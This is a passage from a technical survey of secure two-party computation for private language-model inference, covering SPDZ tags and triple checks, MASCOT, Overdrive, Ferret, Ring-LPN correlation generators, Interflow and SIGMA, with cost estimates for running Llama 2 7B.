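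With α = 17 and x = 12, the tag is 204, which wraps to 2. If the prompt owner adds 1 to its share of x, the value becomes 13 and the correct tag becomes 221, which wraps to 19. To hide the change, the prompt owner would have to add α, which is 17, to its share of the tag. It doesn't know α, so it has to guess, as it would for any other change to x. The chance of guessing right is 1 in 101, or about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with a 64-bit prime.

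The same tag would be weak modulo 256. A cheat who added 128 to x would have to change the tag by 128α, which is 0 if α is even and 128 if α is odd, so a guess would be right half the time. SPDZ2k, a 2018 variant for numbers modulo 2^k, fixes this with extra bits in the values and tags.

When the parties add secrets or multiply them by public numbers, they do the same to the tag shares, so Beaver's formula produces a tagged product from a tagged triple. They open the masked differences d and e without checking them immediately. Before revealing a result, they combine all the values opened so far using random coefficients, and combine the tag shares in the same way. Each party then commits to its total, fixing the number without showing it. The parties open α only after everyone has committed, then check that the totals match.

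Opening α is a problem for long answers because anyone who knows it can forge tags. After the first revealed token, the parties would have to replace all their remaining triples and retag the weights and the key-value cache. Later versions of SPDZ avoid this by checking tags while α stays secret. For a public value v, each party subtracts v times its share of α from its share of the tag. The parties commit to these differences before revealing them, and the two add up to zero if nobody tampered. The parties can therefore run the check before every token. Waiting until the end of the answer would be unsafe because a token computed from altered numbers could leak something about the weights or the prompt.

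Longer computations also weaken the guarantee that tampering will be detected. To save work, Damgård and colleagues use the powers of one random number as the coefficients in the check. They prove that tampering then passes with probability at most (T + 1)/p, where T is the number of opened values and p is the prime. A 2,000-token answer with ordinary triples opens about 2.7 × 10¹³ values, so with a 64-bit prime and one check at the end, the bound is about 1 in 670,000. Independent coefficients, which the parties can expand from a short random seed, would lower the bound to 2/p.

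### Sacrificing one triple to test another

Checking the tags does not detect a triple that was already wrong when it was tagged. The joint decryption in step 5 has no proof of correctness, so a malicious party can shift the result by an amount Δ that it chooses. The parties then hold c = ab + Δ with a valid tag.

SPDZ therefore tests each triple (a, b, c) against a second one (f, g, h). Once both exist, the parties draw a public random number t and open

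ρ = ta − f and σ = b − g.

They then compute and open

tc − h − σf − ρg − σρ.

If c = ab + Δ and h = fg + Δ′, the test gives tΔ − Δ′ because everything else cancels. Two correct triples therefore always give zero. If a cheater chose Δ = 3 and Δ′ = 6, the test gives zero only for t = 2. In general, exactly one value of t lets an incorrect first triple pass, so it passes with probability 1/p. The parties discard the second triple and keep the first.

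This roughly doubles the number of triples they must make. Bit triples are harder to test because t has only two possible values, so a false triple passes half the time. Forty separate tests would make the risk negligible but would sacrifice forty triples. Damgård and colleagues describe a test for whole batches that needs far fewer.

### MASCOT and Overdrive

On a local network of three machines, the 2012 implementation took about 13 milliseconds to prepare one 64-bit multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out online. Its successors mostly try to reduce the preparation time.

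MASCOT (2016) drops homomorphic encryption and applies the oblivious-transfer method for bit triples to whole numbers. If the model owner holds a and the prompt owner holds b, the model owner picks a fresh random r for each bit of b and offers r and r + a. The prompt owner picks r if the bit is 0 and r + a if it is 1. It then multiplies the values it receives by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and adds them. The model owner does the same with the negatives of its random numbers, and the two totals are shares of ab. Each bit of b takes one transfer, so a 64-bit number takes 64.

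A malicious sender could offer different values of a for different bits and learn something about b from whether a later check fails. MASCOT makes extra products and mixes them to prevent this, and it keeps the sacrifice. It needs little computation but a lot of network traffic. Between two desktop machines on a 1-gigabit link, it ran at more than 90 percent of the speed the link allowed.

Overdrive (2018) returned to encryption and offered two variants, of which LowGear is better for two parties. The model owner encrypts a under its own key and sends it. The prompt owner multiplies the ciphertext by b, which it knows, subtracts a random number s, and returns the result. The model owner decrypts this to get ab − s, and the prompt owner keeps s. No step multiplies two ciphertexts, so the ciphertexts can be about 30 percent shorter than in SPDZ.

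LowGear also omits a computationally heavy proof that the prompt owner multiplied correctly, and relies on the tags and the sacrifice to catch errors. This requires a stronger assumption about the encryption, namely that nobody can do anything useful to a ciphertext except add to it or multiply it by known numbers. If this assumption fails, a failed check might reveal part of a secret.

HighGear, the other variant, stays closer to SPDZ but adds up all the parties' proofs and checks only the sum. It becomes faster than LowGear at about ten parties, so two rivals have little reason to use it. Baum, Cozzo and Smart (2019) warned in *Using TopGear in Overdrive* that HighGear implementations used security parameters that were far too low in places, mainly to save memory and bandwidth, so published speeds are comparable only if the security settings match.

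LowGear 2.0 (2023) makes triples and tags together and needs no sacrifice. Bazba (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning*, puts the traffic saving at roughly a third.

### How long ordinary triples would take

Sun and Makri list MASCOT as 72 times as fast as SPDZ at making triples, and LowGear as 5.88 times as fast as MASCOT. Starting from SPDZ's 77 triples per second, that gives about 5,500 for MASCOT and 33,000 for LowGear. These figures are rough because the experiments used different machines and numbers of parties. A gigabit link that is nearly full at 5,500 triples per second carries about 20 kilobytes per triple in each direction.

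Overdrive also tests LowGear with a 128-bit prime on rented Amazon servers with 64 virtual processors each. Two parties produced 190 million triples for every dollar each spent. At $4.256 an hour each, that is about 225,000 triples per second.

Bazba's measurements are newer but come from a much smaller machine, a four-core 2020 MacBook Pro that ran both parties without a real network. Multiplying a 64 × 128 matrix by a 128 × 32 matrix with LowGear 2.0 took 64.4 seconds and 1,525 megabytes offline, and 0.23 seconds and 8.55 megabytes online. The product contains 262,144 multiplications. If each used an ordinary triple, the two parties together would send 32 bytes per multiplication online to open d and e, or 8.39 megabytes in all, almost exactly the measured traffic. The run therefore made about 4,100 ordinary triples per second, each requiring 5.8 kilobytes of traffic in both directions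 combined.

The next table applies these rates to the 6.6 billion weight multiplications per token of Llama 2 7B. Attention would add another 4 percent over the whole answer.

| Method and machines | Triples per second | One token | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDZ, three machines, local network, 2012 | 77 | 2.7 years | 5,400 years |
| MASCOT, two desktops, 1 gigabit per second | about 5,500 | 14 days | 76 years |
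| LowGear, two desktops, 1 gigabit per second | about 33,000 | 2.3 days | 13 years |
| LowGear 2.0, one laptop, 2025 | 4,100 | 19 days | 103 years |
| LowGear, two 64-processor servers | about 225,000 | 8.2 hours | 1.9 years |

Triples can be made independently, so a hundred pairs of servers could finish the last job in a week for the same total cost. At the Amazon price above, each rival would pay about $35 per token, or $70,000 for the answer.

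Faster processors would help only until the network became the limit. At Bazba's 5.8 kilobytes per triple, each party sends 19 terabytes for one token. Sending that over the 24-gigabit link in Rajore and colleagues' test would take 1.8 hours, and 2,000 tokens would take 148 days. De Viti and colleagues tested protocols at 1 to 20 gigabits per second and likewise found that the network can limit those secure against a malicious majority.

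Recent work on SPDZ does not always address this bottleneck. *An LLVM-Based Optimization Pipeline for SPDZ* (Dai, Mendes and Lim, 2025) reports speeds up to 5.56 times those of existing software on heavy algebra, but for the online phase, which was already the faster part.

### Authenticated matrix triples

In 2020, Chen and others extended SPDZ from single numbers to whole matrices. Each party encrypts random shares of A and B and proves that the ciphertexts are well formed. Both parties then compute the product C = AB and the tags under encryption. The encryption scheme allows two multiplications in a row, so the parties can tag C before decrypting anything. If a shift occurs during decryption, the result doesn't match the tag, so the parties don't need the sacrifice. Bazba explains that the traffic for two n × n matrices grows with n² instead of n³.

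This fits the method of keeping one mask on the weights. The rivals make A once, and B holds the 2,000 random input masks as its columns. A rough estimate of the traffic starts from the size of a ciphertext. SPDZ with 64-bit numbers needs about 75 bytes for each number packed into a ciphertext, and the proof about triples that. Making the tags costs about as much again, for a total near 500 bytes per number. (The second multiplication would push this up somewhat.) Each party then sends:

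- 3.3 terabytes for the 6.6 billion entries of A, once
- 2.1 terabytes for the input masks and products of 2,000 tokens

The 24-gigabit link carries all of this in about half an hour. With ordinary triples, each party would send 38,000 terabytes.

The computation shrinks much less. One multiplication of ciphertexts handles about 12,000 numbers, so 2,000 tokens need at least 1.1 billion such multiplications. If each takes a tenth of a second on one processor core, including its share of the proofs and of rearranging numbers inside the ciphertexts, a server with 64 cores would need 20 days for the whole answer, or 14 minutes per token. The first token would take about half an hour, because the parties must also send the encrypted A. The tenth of a second is an assumption, and at a full second the answer would take 200 days. Bazba lists 19 seconds and 102 megabytes for a 32 × 32 product with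 this method, but that test only simulated making the matrix triples, so it doesn't show how long making them would actually take.

Attention can also use matrix triples, with masks that stay on the cached keys and values, but the 2.75 billion activations and exponentials cannot. If each took a single comparison with 63 AND gates, the rivals would need another 170 billion authenticated bit triples.

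### What the tags add to storage

With a 64-bit prime, each share comes with a tag share of the same size, which doubles the size of the material. An ordinary triple grows from 24 to 48 bytes. The material for a 2,000-token answer grows from 330 to 660 terabytes with ordinary triples, and from 128 to 256 gigabytes with matrix triples and kept masks. A 128-bit prime doubles these figures again but leaves more room for fixed-point products, which need spare bits above the value for safe truncation.

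The rivals must also keep the encrypted A if they want to make more input masks later. At 75 bytes per entry, it takes up about 500 gigabytes, more than the finished material does.

To enter a secret in SPDZ, a party learns a tagged random number r and announces the secret minus r. Entering the weights of Llama 2 7B this way takes 6.6 billion tagged random numbers in addition to the triples. But the announced difference has the same form as D = W − A, and the model owner can safely know A, so the rivals could use A both to enter the weights and to multiply by them.

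### Batches and files in MP-SPDZ

Keller's *MP-SPDZ* presents the software that Bazba and De Viti and colleagues used for their tests. It can run the same Python-like program under 30 protocol variants, so the rivals could write the model once and compare MASCOT with LowGear.

By default, each computing thread in MP-SPDZ makes a new batch of material whenever its stock runs out, according to the *Preprocessing* page of the software's manual. Users can set the batch size for some protocols, while others require batches of up to a million. Time and traffic therefore rise in jumps. During a long answer, the model would repeatedly stop in the middle of a token while the parties made more triples.

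The alternative is to read the material from disk, either from a single file for each type of material or from a separate file for each thread. Each file starts with a header that names the protocol and the prime, so that a mismatch causes an error instead of a wrong result. The triples follow in the order a, b, ab, with each value share followed by its tag share.

Separate files per thread also allow named pipes, which pass data from one running program to another without storing it on disk. A generator could then feed the online phase directly, which would remove the need for 660 terabytes of storage, but the answer would appear no faster than the generator could produce the data.

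MP-SPDZ also includes a program that quickly generates fake material for testing. This material has the right format but provides no security. Speeds measured with it cover only the online phase.

### What the rivals get for the cost

SPDZ removes the dealer, so no dealer can tell one rival the other's masks. It also assumes much less about the rivals than a semi-honest protocol does. If the prompt owner changes a weight or the model owner changes a prompt, the check will almost certainly fail and stop the run before the altered result is revealed.

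Damgård and colleagues' protocol detects cheating but stops without naming the cheater. With only two parties, the honest one knows the other cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. De Viti and colleagues point out that a cheater can force repeated aborts, and that no protocol can guarantee a result when a majority may be dishonest. A rival could therefore keep forcing aborts to avoid a bad test result.

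Tags also don't verify that the inputs are genuine. The model owner can enter the weights of a different model, perhaps one trained to do well on tests, and every check will still pass. The rivals would need a separate way to confirm that the weights come from the model in question, such as checking them against a commitment that the model owner published earlier.

Making triples this way is practical for short computations on small models. In twelve hours, the two Amazon servers make 9.7 billion ordinary triples, enough for the weight multiplications of about 97 tokens from a model with 100 million weights. For Llama 2 7B, the same number of triples covers one token and part of the next.

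## Ferret, Ring-LPN and Interflow: short seeds expanded when needed

Methods such as SPDZ send kilobytes for every triple, although a finished triple is only a few dozen bytes. A correlation generator avoids most of this traffic. The two parties jointly make a short seed for each of them, and each then expands its own seed without further communication. This gives them long lists of numbers that together form oblivious transfers or triples.

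If both parties expanded the same ordinary random seed, each would know all of the other's numbers. *Efficient Pseudorandom Correlation Generators from Ring-LPN* (Boyle, Couteau and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires that a party holding one seed be unable to tell the other party's output from random numbers consistent with its own output. The paper also points out that only the generation of the seeds needs protection against cheating, because a dishonest expansion is harmless.

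### Placing a single 1 where the sender cannot see it

Yang, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Ferret*, generate correlated oblivious transfers. In each transfer, the sender holds a random 128-bit string y and a secret string Δ, which is the same for all transfers. The receiver holds a random bit x and the string

z = y XOR xΔ.

The string z equals y if the bit x is 0, and y XOR Δ if x is 1. The sender does not learn x, and the receiver does not learn Δ. If both parties hash their strings, they get an ordinary oblivious transfer of random messages. Two such transfers, one in each direction, make a bit triple.

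Transfers with x = 0 are easy to produce in bulk, because both parties hold the same string. The hard part is placing a 1 at a position the sender does not know. Ferret does this with a tree. The sender starts from one random value and expands it into two using a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random value into a longer random-looking one. The sender then expands each of these into two more, and so on. Suppose the tree has four leaves, numbered 0 to 3, and the receiver wants the 1 at leaf 2.

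1. The first level has a left and a right node. Leaf 2 lies under the right node, so the receiver takes the left node by oblivious transfer and computes leaves 0 and 1 from it.
2. At the second level, the sender offers two sums: leaf 0 XOR leaf 2, and leaf 1 XOR leaf 3. The receiver takes the sum of 1 and 3, removes leaf 1, which it already knows, and gets leaf 3.
3. The sender sends the XOR of all four leaves and Δ. The receiver removes leaves 0, 1 and 3, which leaves leaf 2 XOR Δ.

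The two parties now hold equal strings at positions 0, 1 and 3, and strings that differ by Δ at position 2. A tree with 8,192 leaves needs only 13 oblivious transfers, one per level.

### Turning sparse bits into random ones

Ferret places 1,319 such trees side by side, giving 10.8 million positions, of which 1,319 hold a one. These bits are far too predictable to use directly, so the parties also keep a small stock of 589,760 correlated transfers whose bits are truly random. Each new bit is the XOR of one bit from the trees and ten stock bits chosen by a public rule. Both parties combine their strings by the same rule. Since every step is an XOR, the relation z = y XOR xΔ still holds for the results.

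Without the tree bits, the new bits would be linear equations in the stock bits, and an attacker could solve them. The trees flip about one equation in 8,192. To solve the system, the attacker needs 589,760 unflipped equations, and the chance that a random selection of that many contains no flipped ones is about 1 in 2^104. Each attempt also requires solving the whole system. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no attack can do much better, so the new bits look random. Yang and colleagues chose the sizes so that all known attacks need at least 2^128 operations.

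The parties set aside about 607,000 of the new transfers as the stock for the next batch and use the other 10 million or so. They build the first stock only once, which takes less than a quarter of a second on a network faster than 100 megabits per second.

Ferret sends 0.44 bits per oblivious transfer, or about half a megabyte for 10 million transfers. The established method that Yang and colleagues compared it with sends 128 bits per transfer, or 160 megabytes for the same number. On two rented Amazon machines with five threads each, connected by a gigabit link, Ferret took 19 nanoseconds per transfer, so a batch of 10 million takes about 0.2 seconds.

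For the rivals, this greatly reduces the traffic needed for comparisons. The activations and exponentials in a 2,000-token answer use roughly 170 billion bit triples, which require 340 billion transfers. At Ferret's rates, these transfers take 1.8 hours and 19 gigabytes of traffic, not counting the hashing. The older method would send 5.4 terabytes. These bit triples have no authentication tags, so they are suitable only for semi-honest rivals.

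Ferret can also withstand a malicious party during the generation of the transfers. The receiver checks a random combination of all the leaves, which adds 1 to 3 nanoseconds per transfer. A cheating sender can still guess where some of the ones are and see whether the check fails. A wrong guess stops the protocol, so the sender learns about one bit on average, and the security proof accounts for this leak by assuming a slightly stronger form of LPN. The check does not cover what a party later does with its transfers.

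Whole-number triples gain less. The standard way to build a 64-bit triple uses 128 transfers, and the sender must also send a correction of up to 64 bits for each transfer, or up to about a kilobyte per triple. Supplying triples this way for the 6.6 billion weight multiplications in one token of Llama 2 7B would take about 4.5 hours and generate up to 7 terabytes of traffic.

### Multiplication triples from sparse polynomials

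The Ring-LPN generator makes products of large numbers directly. One party gets a random number x₀, the other gets a random number x₁, and the two hold shares of x₀x₁. Each product supplies one cross term of a triple, so two products give one triple.

The construction works with polynomials. Let a be a random polynomial that both parties know. The model owner picks two secret polynomials e₀ and f₀ with only a few non-zero terms and computes x₀ = a·e₀ + f₀. The prompt owner does the same with e₁ and f₁. Under the Ring-LPN assumption, x₀ and x₁ look like random polynomials, although a few terms determine them. Their product is

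x₀x₁ = a²·e₀e₁ + a·(e₀f₁ + f₀e₁) + f₀f₁.

Because a is public, the parties need only shares of the four sparse products. If one secret term is 3X⁵ and the other is 4X², their product is the single term 12X⁷. The parties make a pair of function secret sharing keys for the function that is 12 at position 7 and 0 everywhere else. Each party evaluates its key at every position and gets a random-looking share of the whole polynomial, without learning the 7 or the 12.

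This gives one product of two very long polynomials, but the rivals want many products of numbers. The generator gets them by evaluating the polynomials at suitable points. For example, the product of 3X + 2 and 5X + 4 is 22X + 94, with numbers modulo 101 and X² replaced by −1. At X = 10, the two factors are 32 and 54, and the product is 11, which equals 32 × 54 modulo 101. At X = 91, the factors are 73 and 55, and the product is 76, which equals 73 × 55 modulo 101. Both points work because their squares equal −1 modulo 101. One polynomial multiplication therefore gives two independent multiplications of numbers, and with polynomials of about a million terms, it gives about a million.

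The parties add SPDZ's authentication tags by extending the keys to also yield each value multiplied by the secret tag key α. This roughly doubles the work.

| Generator | Output per batch | Seed per party | Traffic per party to make the seeds | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-LPN, shared products | 1.05 million | 1.26 MB | 3.45 MB | 10 s on one core |
| Ring-LPN, authenticated triples | 1.05 million | 2.60 MB | 4.22 MB | 20 s on one core |

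These figures are for 124-bit numbers and 128-bit security. Boyle and colleagues estimated the expansion times by timing the main steps separately. Once expanded, a million authenticated triples take up about 100 megabytes per party, and generating them with Overdrive requires almost 2 gigabytes of traffic.

One token's weight multiplications would use about 6,300 of these batches. Each party would send 27 gigabytes, compared with about 19 terabytes under ordinary SPDZ-style generation. Sending the 27 gigabytes would take 9 seconds over the 24-gigabit link in Rajore and colleagues' test. But the expansion would take 35 hours on one core, or 33 minutes on 64 cores if the work divides evenly. The whole answer would still take a month and a half, now limited by the processors.

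Larger batches further reduce the traffic and storage per item, but not the computing. For shared products, a batch 32 times as large needs a seed only about a quarter larger, because each key grows by a fixed amount whenever the number of positions doubles. The work of evaluating the keys still grows in proportion to the output.

### Making the seeds

A trusted dealer could create the keys for 12X⁷. Without a dealer, the two parties must create them through a secure computation, so that neither learns the other's secret term. They add the positions of their terms bit by bit, multiply the values, and jointly build the keys from the shared results. At the settings above, each party's polynomials contain 64 non-zero terms in total, so one seed involves 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of terms.

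This computation itself uses up correlated randomness. Boyle and colleagues calculate that generating the first seed for authenticated triples requires about 25,000 triples, plus some oblivious transfers and related material. They expect an older protocol to supply the triples in under a minute. Later seeds can use part of the previous batch's output.

Malicious parties make this step harder, because the fastest known way to build the keys does not force a party to use the same secret positions throughout. The maliciously secure version adds consistency checks, but as in Ferret, a cheater can still gain about one bit of information on average by guessing. A few extra non-zero terms compensate for this leak.

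Generators also work best with exactly two parties. In a larger group, every pair needs its own seeds, and Boyle and colleagues have no comparably efficient generator of authenticated triples for three or more parties. The two rivals avoid this problem unless they add a third computing party.

### A generator for matrix triples

The rivals would also benefit from seeds for matrix triples, which let them keep one mask on the weights. Boyle and colleagues describe how to make these seeds by combining many seeds for shared products. Multiplying an n₁ × n₂ matrix by an n₂ × n₃ matrix takes about n₁·n₃ times as much seed, and they expect this to be practical for small and medium matrices.

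A weight matrix of width 4,096 and a single vector therefore require 4,096 seeds, which take up about 5 gigabytes per party and take 11 hours to expand on one core. The result covers 256 different matrices, because each seed yields 256 inner products of length 4,096. One party can also reuse its polynomials in later batches while the other picks new ones, so the model owner, who can safely know the weight mask, could keep the same mask for every token.

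The 256 matrix-vector products contain 4.3 billion multiplications, and 4,096 seeds produce the same number of shared products when used one by one. Making matrix triples this way therefore saves storage and online traffic but hardly any expansion time. At this rate, expansion for the weights of Llama 2 7B takes about 17 core-hours per token.

### Small numbers and newer assumptions

The Ring-LPN generator needs a different evaluation point for every product, so a batch of a million products requires a modulus above a million. *Correlated Pseudorandomness from the Hardness of Quasi-Abelian Decoding* (Bombar, Couteau and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by using what are effectively polynomials in several variables. Modulo 3, each variable can be 1 or 2, so 20 variables give 2^20 points, enough for a million products. The method works for every field with more than two elements. In a field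 of two elements, each variable can only be 1, which leaves a single point, so the method cannot make bit triples directly. Bombar and colleagues find severe drawbacks in all the earlier generators they discuss for small fields. In one, the computation grows faster than the square of the output. The rivals can instead make their bit triples from oblivious transfers, as in Ferret.

Bombar and colleagues also raise doubts about the Ring-LPN assumption, which is fairly new in the form that the triple generator needs, where the polynomial modulus splits into as many factors as possible. They show that some moduli resist a broad class of attacks that covers nearly all known ones, while other, very similar moduli fail completely. They give evidence that their own version resists the same class. Its seed size and amount of computation are close to those of the original, although they expect the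 polynomial arithmetic to run noticeably slower until someone optimises it.

A weak assumption could expose the weights used in runs that finished long ago. Masks from an honest dealer can be truly random, in which case no amount of later computing reveals the weights under them. Masks expanded from a seed only look random, so a prompt owner that keeps its own seed and the public differences D = W − A may be able to work out A, and then the weights, if somebody breaks the assumption years later. SPDZ has a similar risk because it relies on encryption, but researchers have studied its assumptions more than splittable Ring-LPN.

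### The cost of expanding

Expanding seeds reduces network traffic but puts more load on the processor and its memory. *SecONNds* (2025), which presents a system for private image recognition, uses oblivious transfers expanded from seeds to save communication, but reports that they need more computing than the older kind, mainly in the LPN step. In Ferret, every output combines ten scattered entries from a table of about 9 megabytes. If the table does not fit in the processor's cache, the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory.

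*Ironman* (2025) speeds up this step with special hardware that places the computation next to the memory chips. It generates oblivious transfers 39 to 237 times as fast as existing software on ordinary processors. Private inference as a whole became only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast, because it includes other work that the hardware does not speed up.

### Cheetah's pool runs dry

Parties with limited memory can expand a small pool of material, use it up, and then expand the next one. *Interflow* (Totonchi Asl, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of doing this in Cheetah, a two-party system that runs image models and uses Ferret's generator for its comparisons. The researchers ran ResNet-50, an image classifier, once with an ordinary PC as the client and once with a ZCU102, a small board that combines a processor with programmable logic.

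| Client | Pool | Refills for one picture | Waiting, share of total time | Waiting, share of comparison time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1,440 MB | 56 | 4.0% | 17.5% | 380 s |
| ZCU102 | 119 MB | 2,269 | 21.7% | 43.0% | 455 s |

On the small board, the supposedly offline work took 43 percent of the time for secure comparisons. The refills took 0.165 seconds each and 374 seconds in total, but they paused the run for only about 99 seconds, presumably because several threads refilled their pools at the same time.

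In a single-core run, one picture used up 515 million transfers on the client. A 2,000-token answer would use roughly 340 billion, about 660 times as many.

### Making the next batch while using the current one

*Interflow* reduces both the storage and the waiting. It saves storage by having the receiver expand its trees only when it is about to use the leaves. In a tree with 256 leaves, the receiver normally stores all the leaves at 16 bytes each, for a total of 4,096 bytes. In *Interflow*, it stores only what it needs to compute them, which is the eight node values it received by oblivious transfer, its eight choice bits and one final correction. These take 152 bytes if each choice bit is stored in its own byte.

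The sender cannot postpone its expansion in the same way, because it needs all the leaves before it can send the sums. It could discard the leaves and recompute them later, but it would then do the work twice.

The programmable logic prepares one batch while the processor uses another in the online protocol, which reduces waiting. Each batch contains 5,888 positions, the smallest number that divides evenly into whole trees and into the groups in which the hardware delivers its output. If batches ended in the middle of a tree, the hardware would rebuild that tree for the next batch, and the total work on trees would rise to 2.34 times the minimum.

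Totonchi Asl and colleagues also shrank the table from about 590,000 entries to 26,214 so that all of it fits on the chip. This raises traffic from 0.44 to 9.2 bits per transfer. The rivals' 340 billion transfers would then take about 390 gigabytes instead of 19, so the smaller table makes sense only when memory is scarcer than bandwidth.

Over a 1-gigabit network, *Interflow* ran ResNet-50 1.26 times as fast as the software version of the same protocol. This is close to the limit for overlapping, which could make the run at most 1.28 times as fast by removing a wait that took 21.7 percent of the running time. Two other image models, SqueezeNet and DenseNet-121, ran 1.42 and 1.30 times as fast. The client's peak memory use fell by up to 37 percent.

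Totonchi Asl and colleagues also built a hardware generator that returned whole batches to main memory, as the software does. Although generation was faster, the system ran at only about three quarters of the software's speed because the online phase still had to stop for each refill.

The only language-model test used a single layer of BERT-base, which reads a text in one pass and does not generate an answer token by token. That layer ran 1.21 times as fast on the 1-gigabit network and 1.17 times as fast on a slower one. Neither BERT nor the image models have a growing key-value cache, and their sequence of operations is fixed, so the contents of the generator's next batch are always predictable. The protocol also assumes semi-honest parties. For rivals with large servers, the PC's result is the better guide to how much time overlapping can save on a run like this one. The PC waited only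 4 percent of the time, so removing the waits would make the run at most 1.04 times as fast.

### When nobody knows how long the answer will be

If the rivals prepare for the full 2,000 tokens, most of the material may go unused. An answer that stops at token 600 is 30 percent of the maximum length but needs only 14 percent of the activations and exponentials, because each later token requires attention over a longer text. At Ferret's speed, making the transfers takes about 15 minutes for 600 tokens and 1.8 hours for 2,000.

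Storage depends on the form in which the rivals keep the material:

- As 16-byte strings, the 340 billion transfers take 5.4 terabytes per party.
- As finished bit triples, at three bits each, they take 64 gigabytes.
- As compact records of the kind *Interflow* uses, the receiver's side of all the transfers would take about 11 gigabytes, but each party is the receiver for only half of them.

The compact records save space but leave more computing for later. Most servers can easily store 64 gigabytes, so the rivals would probably do better to finish the bit triples beforehand. Storing the full Ring-LPN triples for the weights is less practical. An authenticated triple of 124-bit numbers takes 96 bytes, so the 6.6 billion triples for one token take 634 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the seeds.

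One advantage of preparing everything in advance is that it takes fewer rounds of messages. Yang and colleagues note that parties who know the total can run all the batches in parallel, with two rounds altogether, or four against malicious parties. Otherwise each batch starts from material produced by the one before and needs its own rounds. For 34,000 batches and a 10-millisecond round trip, this adds about six minutes of waiting in the semi-honest version, a small delay in exchange for not having to know the length. Parties who hide the length by always generating 2,000 tokens know the total anyway, so they can run the batches in parallel.

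Refilling during the run leaves much less material unused. At Ferret's speed, generating the transfers takes about 0.9 seconds for the first token and about 5.7 seconds for token 2,000. If the online work for each token takes longer than that, a generator running alongside it can finish the next token's material in time. If the online work is faster, the parties wait for the difference at every token, and the waits get longer as the text grows. They can delay these waits by starting with a stock large enough for a typical answer. When the model produces its end marker, at most the rest of that stock and the batch in progress go unused.

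The parties can use these leftovers for the next prompt, because a random transfer or ordinary triple fits any layer and position, unlike the attention material with kept masks, which is tied to one cache. They can also keep seeds they have not yet expanded.

Unlike stored random numbers, a seed always expands to the same output, so a party that restarts from an old backup can produce masks it has already used. After a crash, both parties therefore have to skip to a batch that neither has used. They should also delete seeds after use, because anyone who recorded the traffic and later steals a party's seed can recompute that party's old masks.

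Batches suit token-by-token generation poorly, because a Ring-LPN seed expands into a million triples at once, whether or not the parties need them all. A pseudorandom correlation function would remove this mismatch. It lets two parties derive an almost unlimited supply of correlated values from short keys (ALMASTY, *Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Variable-Density LPN, Revisited*, 2023). Each value has an index, so the parties could compute only the triples that the next token requires and store a single counter. *Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Ring-LWR* (Hasler, Reisert and Küsters, 2025) studies such functions for protocols like SPDZ.

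Teranishi and Tanaka (2025) face a more extreme form of the same problem in *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers*. Two servers run a secret controller for a machine, with no planned end, and the client sends them fresh triples at every time step. They suggest that the servers could use correlation functions to make the triples themselves, but leave this to future work.

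Speed has been the main obstacle. According to ALMASTY's *Fast Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Sparse LPN* (2025), earlier functions either were slow or relied on new assumptions. The paper presents the first fast construction based on a well-established assumption, a variant of LPN in which each equation involves only a few of the secret bits.

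## SIGMA and FuseFSS: a dealer's keys, measured in gigabytes

If the rivals accept a dealer, they need neither encryption nor seeds. The dealer draws every mask, computes the material in the clear and sends each party its part. *SIGMA* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) presents the first complete system of this kind to rely on function secret sharing keys for transformers, the type of model behind GPT and Llama. The paper reports the size of the keys, so some of the estimates above can be checked against measurements. SIGMA assumes a trusted dealer and two semi-honest parties, who can be the model owner and the prompt owner.

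### Values that stay masked

In SIGMA, both parties know the masked version of every intermediate value, but neither knows the mask. For each function the parties need to apply, the dealer makes keys for a shifted version that removes the input's mask, applies the original function and adds the output's mask.

One example is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, with values modulo 256. The secret is 7 and its mask is 100, so both parties know 107. The dealer has chosen 31 as the mask of the result. The parties evaluate their keys on 107 and get shares of 7 + 31 = 38. They exchange these shares, and 38 becomes the public input of the next step, whose keys the dealer made for the mask 31. A real step may take several keys and several rounds of messages, but it also starts and ends with masked values.

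This ties each key to one place in the computation. Unlike an ordinary triple, a leftover SIGMA key works only on a value that carries the mask the dealer chose for it. The masks of a new token are linked to those in the key-value cache, so unused keys from one conversation are of little use in the next.

### How a key answers a comparison

The simplest function secret sharing key hides a single point. The parties can evaluate it at any point, and the XOR of their results is 1 at the hidden point and 0 at all others.

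Suppose the possible inputs are 0 to 7 and the hidden point is 5. The inputs are the leaves of a tree with three levels, and each input's bits give the path to its leaf. For 5, which is 101 in binary, the path goes right, left, right. The dealer gives each party a different random starting value and a control bit, which is 0 for one party and 1 for the other. Both parties also receive the same corrections, one for each level.

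To evaluate its key at a public point, a party walks down the tree towards that point. At each node it expands its current value with a pseudorandom generator and, if its control bit is 1, XORs in the correction for that level. While the walk follows the path to 5, the two parties hold unrelated values and opposite control bits. The dealer has calculated the corrections so that the parties' values and control bits become equal as soon as the walk leaves that path. From there on the parties do identical computations, so their values and control bits stay equal down to the leaf. Neither party can tell where the walk leaves the path, because each sees only its own random-looking values.

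A comparison uses the same walk. If the public point is 6 (110 in binary), its path separates from the path of 5 at the second level, where 6 goes right and 5 goes left, so 6 is larger. The XOR of the two parties' control bits changes from 1 to 0 only at that level. Each party records whether its own control bit changed at each level, then XORs the records for the levels where the public point goes right. The two results are shares of a bit that is 1 if the public point is larger and 0 otherwise. If the public point is 4 (100), the paths separate at the third level, where 4 goes left, so the bit is 0.

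SIGMA needs one such walk per comparison. Earlier systems evaluated a more complicated key twice, which took more than four times as much computing.

### Looking up a table

Exponentials and activation functions have no short formula in whole-number arithmetic, so SIGMA looks up their values in public tables. The lookup protocol comes from *Pika* (Wagh, 2022).

Suppose a table holds the squares of 0 to 7, the secret index is 3 and its mask is 6. The parties open 3 + 6, which wraps to 1 modulo 8. They also hold a key whose hidden point is the mask, 6. Each party evaluates the key at all eight positions to get its share of a list with a 1 at position 6 and zeros elsewhere. Both then pair table entry i with list position 1 − i. Entry 3 is paired with position −2, which wraps to 6, so the 1 selects that entry's value, 9. The parties then use a little more prepared randomness to turn the result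 into ordinary shares.

A larger table needs only a slightly longer key, but each additional bit of the index doubles the computation because the parties evaluate every position. A direct table for the 48-bit numbers that SIGMA uses for Llama 2 7B would have 281 trillion entries.

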